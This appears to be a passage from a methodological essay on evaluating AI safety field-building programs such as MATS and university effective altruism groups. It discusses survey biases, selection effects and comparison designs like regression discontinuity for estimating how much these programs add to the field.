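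Epidemiologists who start from patients usually also question similar people without the disease. In the example, surveying graduates outside AI safety would show that 4.8% of them had attended a group. The funder would then know that attendance was unusually common among workers, but not whether it had led them into the field. Neither of Coefficient Giving's surveys had a comparison group. They relied on respondents to judge which influences had mattered, which is like asking the 250 attendees to identify the 50. Like program alumni, respondents may misremember or give too much credit out of gratitude.

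### How Open Philanthropy chose people in 2020

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200 to complete a survey that probably took about three hours. Of those invited, 217 replied, a 90% response rate, so non-response is a much smaller problem than in the MATS alumni surveys. The results depend mainly on whom Open Philanthropy invited.

Its staff asked well-connected advisers to recommend people who did, or wanted to do, the work it considered most important for the long-term future, including AI safety, preventing pandemics, and building the effective altruism community. An adviser was supposed to recommend only people who seemed worth a few hours of the adviser's help each year. The adviser also had to be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Finally, the adviser's opinion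 of the person's prospects had to have risen substantially since mid-2017.

Open Philanthropy also wanted respondents who knew effective altruism, or someone in its community, well enough not to find the questions strange. This probably inflated the programs' share of the credit, because people who had reached the same work through an ordinary academic or engineering career were less likely to be invited. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that respondents would rate.

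Eli Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel ran the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021). Of the respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Many respondents hadn't settled on a field. The results therefore describe a well-connected group of people concerned about the long-term future, only some of whom worked on AI safety.

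### Four ways of asking what mattered

Open Philanthropy first asked people to list anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above what was normal for people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. It later showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion forums. It drew four measures from the answers.

| Measure | What respondents did | What the measure misses |
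|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Described influences in their own words | How much each one mattered |
| Top factors | Chose the four most important influences they had described | Moderate help to many people |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 listed influences | Most influences that were not on the list |
| Top influences | Chose up to three, mainly from the 34 | Moderate help, and most influences not on the list |

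"Slightly helped", "helped" and "helped a lot" were worth 1, 3 and 10 impact points, and the corresponding answers about hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could give each of the two extreme ratings to at most three influences. If someone chose two ratings for the same influence, staff averaged them.

The choice of 1, 3 and 10 was a judgement call that greatly affects the results. An influence that slightly helped 100 people gets the same score as one that helped 10 people a lot. If "helped a lot" means that someone would otherwise have gone into finance, and "slightly helped" means that they enjoyed a blog, a ratio of ten to one is probably far too low.

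Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by its best guess at how much good their career would do. To get an influence's total, multiply each respondent's weight by the score they gave that influence, then add up the results. One "helped a lot" from someone with a weight of 100 therefore counts as much as "slightly helped" from 100 people with a weight of 10 each. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher.

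Weighting makes sense if some people will do far more good than others, but it adds a forecast of each person's impact to an already uncertain answer. Advisers assigned the weights after reading people's career histories and plans, often without knowing them. OpenAI, for example, scored much higher with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Advisers who thought well of jobs at OpenAI could have raised its score by giving its staff higher weights. Open Philanthropy found that dropping about 30% of respondents, those with the lowest weights, made little difference to the main results, but this doesn't test how much the results depend on the few very high weights.

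### What the 2020 respondents credited

The organisations and groups that did well on most measures were 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university effective altruism groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also did well on most measures. Respondents gave organisations about 60–70% of the credit they assigned to items on the list, written works 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. When they named influences unprompted, about 30% of the credit they gave to specific people, organisations, works or groups went to individuals they had talked to.

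More than half of the 867 top factors fell outside all these categories. Some were vague references to the effective altruism community, but many were things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament. A survey that offered only a list of programs would have missed them and made the programs look more important.

The rankings also depended on whether respondents were prompted with a list of possible influences. Local groups came first, or tied for first, on the unprompted measures but fourth or seventh on the prompted ones. Open Philanthropy came 13th or 15th on the unprompted measures and first or second on the prompted ones. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, since respondents knew who would read their answers and may have credited it for funding other items. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% contradicted themselves by choosing a listed influence over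 one they had earlier ranked among their top four factors. Prompting may remind people of help they had forgotten, but it may also lead them to name organisations they like. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell which answers were more accurate and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought that a few efforts might have more than 100 times as much impact as the others. The best of the 34 influences received only about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and they concluded that the differences were smaller than they had thought possible. However, the survey's method limited the differences it could find. Respondents could give one influence at most ten times as many points as another that had slightly helped them, and the list contained only influences that staff already considered important. Fewer than 16 people named the third-placed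 organisation among their unprompted top factors, so those answers were also unlikely to show a hundredfold gap.

The scores also aren't adjusted for cost or size. University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to all effective altruism groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. This is good evidence that many of the people Open Philanthropy admired had been involved in those four groups. It's weaker evidence that the groups were unusually effective, because some were older than groups elsewhere, and the advisers may have been more likely to notice students at famous universities.

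### The 2023 survey

Asya Bergal published results from the second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, as well as people early in their careers who seemed promising. Respondents listed, unprompted, the four most important influences on their current career path, and 60% named at least one program or organisation that her team was funding.

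| Influence | Respondents who named it, out of 329 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online, an early BlueDot course | 5 | 2% |

These percentages are shares of respondents, so they can't be compared directly with the 2020 scores, which are shares of all points or listings. For example, 25% of respondents in 2023 named university groups, but if every respondent named four influences, those groups would make up only about 6% of the listings.

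Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building. Someone recruited through such an organisation has usually had contact with at least one program, so the 60% figure is probably too high. Respondents may also have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because Coefficient Giving was asking. Her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but she doesn't publish a corrected figure.

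The answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, which is especially unfair to newer programs. MATS had only about 157 alumni by the end of 2023, while university groups had been running for years, so the gap between 2% for MATS and 25% for university groups partly reflects how many people each had reached. Bergal also says that people now more often discover AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism, so a survey today could give quite different results.

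Even if all 60% were right about what had influenced them, Coefficient Giving's money may not have made the difference. Without it, some of the programs might have found another funder or run on a smaller budget.

### The Effective Altruism Survey and newer evidence

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a much larger survey open to anyone involved in effective altruism. About 2,000 people took part in 2024. In results reported by 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents called that organisation important for getting them involved, and 34% named it as one of the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. 80,000 Hours presents these results as evidence that it remains one of the main routes into the community.

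The 59% is almost three times the 20% in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, and much of the difference probably comes from how the question was asked. People taking the Effective Altruism Survey could tick as many factors as they liked, and those who ticked any chose 3.7 on average. When the same survey asked where they had first heard of effective altruism, and allowed only one answer, 16% chose 80,000 Hours. Recruitment mattered less, since leaving out the almost one-fifth of respondents who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours only lowers the 59% to 53%.

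Among respondents, 45% cited personal contacts as a factor in getting involved, second only to 80,000 Hours, and 31% cited local or university groups. Highly engaged respondents cited personal contacts more often (61%) than less engaged ones (27%). Meeting people may make newcomers more committed, but committed people also meet more people. Many respondents work on global poverty, animal welfare or nothing related to effective altruism, so the survey can't show how people enter AI safety specifically.

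Recent AI safety surveys are mostly about hiring. 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI how job seekers could best improve their skills (*Survey results*, 2025). The programs that several leaders suggested were, in order, BlueDot's courses, the Talos fellowship, MATS, and the fellowships run by GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. These answers show which programs employers think well of, and that good opinion can help a graduate get an interview, but the leaders weren't describing their own careers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed. It described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

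### People who were put off or left

Rose describes the 2020 data as mainly about success stories. It mostly leaves out people who started towards the work but turned away, and people who might have started under different conditions.

In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the 4,750 attendees who do other work would have entered AI safety if their group hadn't discouraged them. The groups' net contribution would then fall from 50 people to 20. A survey of workers would still find that 25% had attended a group, and those respondents could all truthfully say that the group had helped them.

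Negative ratings in the 2020 survey don't solve this problem. They made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences, which suggests that people who stayed in the field had rarely felt held back. Respondents were more often negative about organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning, although some of these also ranked among the most helpful. An influence that strongly attracts some people and repels others will look better in such a survey than it should, because most of the people it repelled are never invited to respond.

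The surveys also miss people who stayed but achieved little. Open Philanthropy tended not to invite people who had been in the field for years without doing anything its advisers found impressive. Two programs that each produced five outstanding researchers could therefore look equally good, even if one had trained 20 people and the other 500.

### Several programs and one career

Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that she discovered 80,000 Hours before university, joined Oxford's effective altruism group, and then did fellowships at ERA and GovAI. Each of these four programs could count her career as one of its outcomes. Kidd, who now runs MATS, listed seven influences in order of importance, with his university's effective altruism group first and the research phase of MATS last. His unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk,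 a research organisation, was sixth.

In the 2023 survey, the same respondent could name a university group, 80,000 Hours and a conference. The three percentages in the table add up to 57%, but because they can overlap, the share who named at least one of the three could be anywhere from 25% to 57%. The 60% for all funded programs counts each person once.

Overlap between fellowships creates the same problem in placement records. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, seven between MATS and ARENA, and 13 between GovAI and ERA.

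Someone might join a student group, speak to an adviser and complete a fellowship before entering the field. A funder can handle this shared credit by asking about each program separately or by dividing the credit for that person's career among the programs.

| What the person needed | Careers lost if only the group closed | If only the adviser left | If only the fellowship closed | Sum | Equal split |
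|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | ⅓ each |
| Any one of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ each |
| The group and either of the others | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ each |

Asking about each program separately gives the right answer for a funder deciding whether to close one, but the answers may not add up to one career. An equal split always does, which makes it convenient for calculating a funder's total. It would mislead anyone deciding what to close, though, because closing one program doesn't lose a third of a career in any of these cases.

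The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit less crudely. Each program's share is the average difference it makes when the programs are added one at a time, in every possible order. In the last row, the group gets two-thirds of the credit for the career, and the adviser and the fellowship get a sixth each. An evaluator using this rule would have to know what the person would have done under all eight combinations of the three programs. People who struggle to say what they would have done without one program are unlikely to answer well for all eight combinations.

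Open Philanthropy used a rougher method of splitting credit in 2020. When respondents named 80,000 Hours' coaching as a top factor, staff split the credit equally between 80,000 Hours and the coach. They also expressed each influence's score as a share of the total. These shares can show which influences respondents valued more, but they could have stayed the same if all the programs had been half as effective.

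A survey could instead ask people how likely they would be to work in the field if each program, taken alone, had not existed, and then how likely if none of them had. Someone might answer 90% without a particular fellowship and 20% without any of the programs. If those estimates were right, removing the fellowship alone would lower that person's chance of being in the field by 10 percentage points, while removing every program would lower it by 80.

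## Admissions data and the effect of selecting strong applicants

Most selective programs score their applicants before the program starts. These scores record how promising participants were at the time, which alumni and workforce surveys can only reconstruct later. The scores can help show how much of a program's placement rate comes from selecting strong applicants.

Applicants are already a selected group, because they have to hear about a program, often through a student group, a friend or a website about AI safety, and then care enough to apply. Thomas-Walters quotes Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, as writing in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, and that its organisers will therefore never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

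The program then admits some applicants, and some of those accept. This last step can work in the opposite direction, since someone with a permanent job offer from a safety organisation may turn a fellowship down. Kidd defends choosing the strongest applicants by arguing that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, because MATS pays less and has less prestige than a full-time job at such an organisation. Probably few fellows had such an offer when they joined, but without MATS they might have received one six months later or joined another fellowship in the meantime.

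Comparing fellows with rejected applicants removes some selection bias, because everyone in the comparison heard about the program and applied. The two groups still differ because admissions staff and mentors deliberately choose applicants they consider stronger.

### Cream-skimming

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program. A hundred of them have excellent records, and 80% of those will enter the field with or without the program. So will 20% of the other 900, for a total of 260 people.

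Now suppose the program admits 90 of the excellent applicants and ten of the others, and teaches them nothing useful. Its placement rate is 74%, while only 21% of the people it rejected enter the field. But the field gains the same 260 people it would have gained without the program. A second program draws 100 names at random from the same pool and raises each person's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points. Its placement rate is only 41%, but it adds 15 people to the field, so a funder who compared placement rates would choose the wrong program.

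Cream-skimming means admitting the people most likely to succeed anyway, which raises a program's reported outcomes without raising its effect. Performance targets can encourage it, but a program can also do it unintentionally by picking the best applicants.

Picking the best applicants can still make sense, because they may learn more from a good mentor and their work may be worth much more. A commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* who has rated applicants for ML4Good said that a camp of 15 is run mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar point that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to find a role without help. Both could be right. If a top fellow's work is worth ten times an ordinary fellow's, raising the top fellow's chance of entering the field by two percentage points does as much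 good as raising the ordinary fellow's by 20. No program has estimated how much more a top fellow's work is worth or how much the program changes each fellow's chance of entering the field.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2026, it offered places to 5.7% of applicants. Most details about the summer 2026 round come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 short analyses dated May 2026 and meant to help plan the autumn round. Its commentary sometimes contradicts its tables, which are more reliable.

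According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. Language models then graded these applicants against a rubric, and the scores largely determined who advanced. In the empirical track, which was the largest, MATS says it took about the top 600. Across all tracks, 804 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular research streams. The mentors who led the streams ranked the candidates they wanted, 189 in total. MATS offered places to 126 of them and waitlisted the other 63.

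Several factors that helped applicants get into MATS would also help someone enter the field without it. In the empirical track, research skills made up half the score, and MATS reduced that half by up to 40% for applicants whose experience was far from the streams' work. Having a referee at an AI safety organisation predicted being ranked better than having any other type of referee, and applicants with such a referee already know someone in the field who will vouch for them. MATS recommends continuing to score applicants' publication records because they were the most consistent predictor across cohorts.

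Applicants' views on AI risks also mattered. MATS asked applicants to order AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top-scoring fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Taking part in more kinds of AI safety activity made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked an applicant, so the process doesn't simply reward people for having attended other programs.

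About 26% of applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Presumably some had improved since their last application, and some applicants with little chance had not reapplied. In either case, people who keep trying after a rejection are probably more likely than most to enter the field by some route.

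### What the scores predicted

After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines the coding test MATS used in the three cohorts before summer 2026. People with higher scores were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them higher during the program. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* repeats the analysis with everything the application measured.

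| MATS cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | All application features and mentors' ratings (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 (499 applicants) | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 0.08 (57 fellows) |
| 8.0 | 0.70 (894 applicants) | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 0.34 (67 fellows) |
| 9.0 | 0.78 (924 applicants) | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 0.26 (55 fellows) |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 would mean no relationship. R² is the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that the application features account for.

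Pooling the three correlations gives about −0.09, with a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. A strong positive relationship among fellows is therefore unlikely. But mentors never rated the applicants MATS rejected, so the data can't show how someone who couldn't code would have done. MATS overstates the result when it treats it as significant evidence against using the test.

Selection may even have produced the negative correlations. Coding scores correlated most negatively with mentors' ratings of fellows' commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). To be admitted, weak coders need more strength in other areas than excellent coders do. Among the people admitted, coding skill and commitment can therefore be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among applicants.

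The R² values need adjusting because a model with many features and few people will fit some of the noise. The model seems to have used five features in the first cohort and nine in the later two. In samples of this size, features with no predictive value would produce average R² values of about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 for the three cohorts. Adjusting for this leaves about 0, 0.23 and 0.12. MATS's summary that applications explain "at most ~25%" of the variation is wrong for the published figures, since one is 0.34, but about right for the adjusted ones.

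Even a perfect application form might not predict these ratings well. Mentors score fellows on four dimensions, but MATS found that the four scores mostly rise and fall together, so they largely measure one overall impression. The average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors had also chosen the fellows they were rating, so they had some reason to view them favorably.

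### Range restriction

If a program admits only people with high scores, its fellows' scores will all be similar, and similar scores can't explain why some fellows do much better than others. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. If the program selects on the score alone and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among those admitted is

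r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Suppose that the correlation between admissions scores and later performance among all applicants (r) is 0.5, and the program takes the top tenth by score. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of fellows' scores is about 0.41 times that of applicants' scores (u), and the correlation among fellows (r′) is about 0.23. The score accounts for 25% of the variation in performance among applicants but only about 5% among fellows. With 60 fellows, an evaluator couldn't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.23 from zero.

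MATS's coding scores were probably less restricted than this, since an AUC of 0.7 means that the scores of admitted and rejected applicants overlapped considerably. A take-home test designed by Anthropic is a more extreme case, because few applicants reached it. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives a correlation of 0.05 between the application score and the test result among 87 people, with a 95% range of −0.17 to 0.26. The application score might have predicted the results quite well if every applicant had taken the test.

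Two student groups have run similar checks on their introductory fellowships, which are discussion courses about effective altruism, not AI safety. Yale's group compared fellows' interview scores with their later involvement in the group, which ranged from dropping out of the course to becoming president. The correlations in four rounds between spring 2019 and summer 2020 were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group concluded that its scores weren't worth the effort and decided to admit everyone above a basic standard. However, each round had at most 17 fellows, so the estimates were very uncertain. In autumn 2019, for example, the 95% range ran from −0.37 to 0.69. Range restriction was also a problem, mainly in summer 2020, when the group interviewed 40 people for about 15 places. In spring it had admitted most interviewees.

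At the London School of Economics (LSE) group, which rejected about 60% of its applicants, total application scores moderately predicted fellows' overall performance, accounting for about 35% of the variation. As at Yale, they didn't predict engagement with the group. Almost all the useful information came from the interviews, which were group discussions much like the course itself. Facilitators judged both the interviews and the course discussions, so their first impressions may have carried over. Written answers meant to show altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't predict overall performance at all.

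LSE also compared admitted and rejected applicants. Those admitted were 35% more likely to engage with the group, but the difference disappeared once organisers accounted for application scores. The sample was small and covered only the term of the course, but without that adjustment the organisers would have attributed engagement to the fellowship that the scores could explain.

### Near the threshold and far from it

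Some of the uncertainty arises because junior researchers are hard to judge. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) includes an exercise in which an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 people who were junior and already motivated by AI safety when they met. The researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale with most scores between 5 and 8. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation was 1.37. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

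This is one person's judgement, mostly after a single meeting, and the researcher guessed the original ratings in hindsight. Knowing how people turned out may have biased those guesses towards the later ratings, in which case the true changes were larger. Beth Barnes's experience also suggests that early assessments can underrate people. She told LawrenceC that she had probably missed the usual threshold on the coding test for MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp she attended. By the time he wrote, she was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center.

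The ML4Good commenter, by contrast, couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted finishing in the top tenth. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if admissions ratings predicted nothing, the lowest-rated person in a camp of 15 would turn out best only once in 15 camps on average.

Noise in admissions scores is useful to an evaluator running a regression discontinuity, a design that compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The comparison is fair if scores can't separate the last person admitted from the first person rejected. But if scores predict success well, the best applicants would mostly have succeeded anyway, so a high placement rate is weak evidence of the program's effect.

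The same scores can be poor at ranking applicants who are close together and good at ranking those who are far apart. If the changes in the 60 ratings follow a bell curve and don't depend on where someone started, two people who begin 0.2 points apart have a 46% chance of swapping places. The chance falls to 30% at one point apart and 6% at three points. An evaluator could reasonably treat people 0.2 points apart as equals, but comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would mix the program's effect with large differences that existed beforehand.

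The MATS data are less consistent near the bottom of the last stage. Mentors ranked 30% of the third-lowest tenth of applicants, slightly more than the 28% they ranked in the third-highest, and about a quarter of everyone they ranked came from the bottom 30%. The table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* therefore doesn't support the paper's recommendation to reject everyone below about the 30th to 40th percentile of that stage on the grounds that they have almost no chance.

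One possible reason is that some people with low scores reached the last stage by other routes. Fourteen of them had failed the scoring stage but had trained under Neel Nanda, who runs his own selection process. Mentors ranked 57% of this group, mostly through Nanda's process, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. Mentors evidently learn things from working with someone that the score doesn't measure. To make fair comparisons at MATS, an evaluator would need the scores and each stream's separate mentor ranking.

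The low R² values show that the scores poorly predict mentors' ratings of fellows, but they don't measure how well the scores predict who would have entered the field without MATS. Having a referee at a safety organisation might say little about how someone will perform over 12 weeks but be a very good predictor of whether they would have found a job anyway. MATS could therefore be selecting many people who would have entered the field anyway, even though it can't predict who will do best in the program. Checking this would require following up rejected applicants to see which of the same features predicted their entry into the field.

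### Selection as a service

A program that taught its fellows nothing could still be useful if it found good people more cheaply than employers can. In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a reader argued that employers can learn something about a candidate from their admission to a competitive program, which saves the cost of searching for and assessing candidates. Some of what looks like selection bias would then be a benefit of the program. Thomas-Walters agreed that screening is a real service, even if it creates no additional placements.

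Screening applicants also benefits mentors. Kidd describes mentors, rather than fellows, as MATS's main client. They volunteer their time, and the best of them want to work only with the best applicants. Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, and MATS found the same shortage of senior mentors that Żurek describes when it conducted interviews in late 2025. In summer 2026, the scoring stage removed 1,187 applicants before mentors had to consider them. LawrenceC says first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctoral program are expected to spend about ten minutes on an application. At that rate, the scores saved mentors about 200 hours, or more if several mentors would have read each application.

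Saving those hours is worthwhile only if the scores select the right people, and the evidence that they do is weak. The fellowship is probably a better screen than the application. By the end, a mentor has watched someone do research for about three months and can write a reference based on that work. Based on its interviews, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations. These would help employers compare fellows from different streams, but would help less if each mentor's ratings mostly reflected one overall impression of the fellow.

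Thomas-Walters suggests measuring the benefit by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Their guesses would be rough, but employers could also use their records to compare fellows they hired with other hires on how many people they interviewed, how long the vacancy stayed open, and how well the new employee was doing a year later. For mentors, a program could record the hours they spend on selection per accepted fellow, and compare streams that use central scores with streams whose mentors review every applicant.

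Separating the value of selection from the value of training is harder. Another commenter on the audit proposed that a program choose among its qualified applicants by lottery and give the losers a certificate saying they had qualified. Employers would then know that these applicants had met the program's standard, even though they hadn't done the fellowship. MATS could try something similar with people who stay on its waiting list, since mentors have already ranked them. If employers were as keen to hire people from the waiting list as fellows, and as satisfied with them afterwards, much of MATS's value to employers would come from selecting people, which costs far less than paying and housing them for 12 weeks.

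Rejection can discourage people from working on AI safety. LawrenceC had spoken to a few people who gave up on the field after MATS or another program, REMIX, rejected them. If some of them were as able as the people admitted, the loss of their work should be weighed against the time that screening saved employers and mentors. Their departure would also lower the share of rejected applicants who enter the field, making the program look more effective when its participants are compared with rejected applicants.

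## Comparisons with applicants who were turned away

Following up with rejected applicants can help evaluators estimate how many accepted applicants would have entered the field anyway, which they can't learn from placement records. In September 2026, Thomas-Walters found no published follow-up of rejected applicants, and none appears to have come out since. How much evaluators could learn from one depends on which rejected applicants they choose and how many there are.

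### All rejected applicants, or only similar ones

The simplest comparison is between a program's participants and everyone it turned away. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and left 2,077 applicants without one. The counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* imply that about two-thirds of those 2,077 dropped out of the process before any mentor considered them. These applicants' outcomes are a poor guide to what fellows would have done without the program.

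Selection bias usually widens the gap between accepted and rejected applicants, so the gap can still serve as an upper bound on the program's effect. A gap of five percentage points in a large sample would suggest that the program does little to bring people into the field, but a gap of 50 points could come entirely from selection.

A better comparison pairs each fellow with a rejected applicant who has a similar degree, publication record and work history. This removes selection bias only if the records include everything that affected both admission and later entry into the field, and at MATS they probably don't. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median correlation of only about 0.20 between applicants' central scores and their rankings by each research stream, with negative correlations in some streams. Mentors were evidently responding to other things as well. If a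 mentor chose one of two similar applicants because that person was determined to work on AI safety with or without the program, a matched comparison would include the results of that determination in the program's estimated effect.

### The EAGx conference study

Evaluators can also measure both groups before and after the program and compare how much each changed. This design is called difference-in-differences, and its estimate is

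(after − before, for participants) − (after − before, for the comparison group)

The groups can start at different levels, but the evaluator has to assume that they would have changed by the same amount without the program.

The closest study so far is *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, in which James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024) evaluated EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference they had helped to organise. They surveyed attendees shortly before it began and non-attendees, recruited largely through a mailing list, in the following two months. They surveyed both groups again about six months later. Twenty numerical questions covered topics such as friends in the movement, donations, views on which causes deserve priority, and how recently people had volunteered or applied for a relevant job. They didn't ask what people had gained from the conference, since attendees who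 had enjoyed it might exaggerate.

Sixty-five attendees and 69 non-attendees answered the first survey, and 38 of those attendees and 40 of those non-attendees answered the second. Attendees were already much more involved at the start, with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees. Neither group then changed much, and their changes did not differ significantly on 19 of the 20 measures.

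The exception was donations over the previous six months, which rose by A$43 among attendees and fell by A$1,263 among non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this difference is spurious because some Australians donate once a year, just before the tax year ends in June, and only the first survey covered June. Leaving out three people who probably did this reduced the difference from A$1,306 to A$341, which was no longer significant.

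Fodor and Tidmarsh conclude that they can rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, but smaller effects could still matter. A commenter calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on its scales, which could mean that a fifth of attendees had moved up one point. Detecting that difference reliably would have taken about 200 people in each group.

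Another commenter pointed out that people who attend regularly may have settled at a high level of involvement. Their answers would then stay the same even if the conferences were keeping them involved. First-time attendees would be more informative, but the survey didn't identify them. CEA, which supports the conferences, replied that it mainly hopes for concrete career changes and that much of the value comes from a few cases. A survey of 38 attendees could easily miss those. The study is decent evidence against a large average change in involvement, but little evidence about careers.

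Difference-in-differences would add little to a study of who enters AI safety. Few fellowship applicants already have a full-time job in the field, so accepted and rejected applicants both start near zero. Subtracting those starting values gives almost the same result as comparing the share of each group that ends up working in the field.

### Near-misses

A near-miss comparison follows the last people admitted and the first people rejected. At MATS, the obvious near-misses are the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list. Kidd has described many of MATS's rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers. He thinks that without programs like MATS, junior researchers would apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Following up with the people on the waiting list would show how often they do this and how often it works. One commenter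 on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to report what they are doing now, which would cost about $3,000 for the whole list.

Applicants who were narrowly rejected usually differ a little from those who got in. Suppose that, without the program, the share of applicants who enter the field would rise by ten percentage points for each point of admissions score, and that the program adds another ten for those admitted. If an evaluator compares everyone within one point of the cutoff and scores are evenly spread, those above it score one point higher on average than those below it. The difference in the share entering the field is then 20 percentage points, twice the program's true effect. A narrower band would reduce this bias but leave fewer people to compare.

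### Regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity deals with this bias by estimating how the outcome changes with the score on each side of the cutoff, then measuring the jump between the two lines where they meet it. The evaluator takes applicants whose scores are within a distance h of the cutoff and fits the equation

Yᵢ = α + τDᵢ + β(Sᵢ − c) + γDᵢ(Sᵢ − c) + εᵢ

Yᵢ is 1 if applicant i works in the field at the follow-up and 0 if not. Sᵢ is the applicant's score, c is the cutoff, and Dᵢ is 1 for scores at or above the cutoff and 0 below it. α is the predicted entry rate just below the cutoff, and τ is the jump at the cutoff, which is the effect. The slope is β below the cutoff and β + γ above it, and εᵢ covers everything else that affects Yᵢ. In the example above, the lines might reach the cutoff at 55% and 65%, which gives the correct answer of ten percentage points.

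The design depends on several assumptions, most of which an evaluator can check at least partly.

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| Without the program, entry would change smoothly with the score at the cutoff | See whether anything recorded before the decision, such as publications, jumps there |
| Staff didn't move favoured applicants over the line | Look for an unusual number of scores just above the cutoff |
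| Crossing the cutoff changes who attends | Plot attendance against the score |
| Nothing else changes at the cutoff | Find out what near-misses received instead |
| Straight lines fit well near the cutoff | Try wider and narrower bands, and look for jumps at false cutoffs |
| The evaluator can trace both groups equally well | Compare the share traced on each side |

Some programs would violate the fourth assumption. The Horizon Career Accelerator invites its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on talent lists. If that helps them, the comparison will understate the accelerator's effect relative to no help at all.

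Regression discontinuity doesn't require an arbitrary cutoff. The commenter who has rated applicants for ML4Good objected that the program can admit everyone who meets a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places. The method still works in that case, as long as raters don't decide whom they want and then adjust the scores.

Because some people decline offers and some rejected applicants get in later, τ is the effect of scoring above the cutoff rather than of attending. Dividing τ by the jump in attendance at the cutoff gives the effect of attending for people whose attendance depended on which side they fell. This assumes that an offer has no effect on people whose attendance it doesn't change. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted places in summer 2026, which was 86% of those with offers. If 20% of near-misses later became fellows, a ten-point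 jump in entry would imply that attending has an effect of about 15 points, since 10 / (0.86 − 0.20) ≈ 15.

### A lottery among finalists

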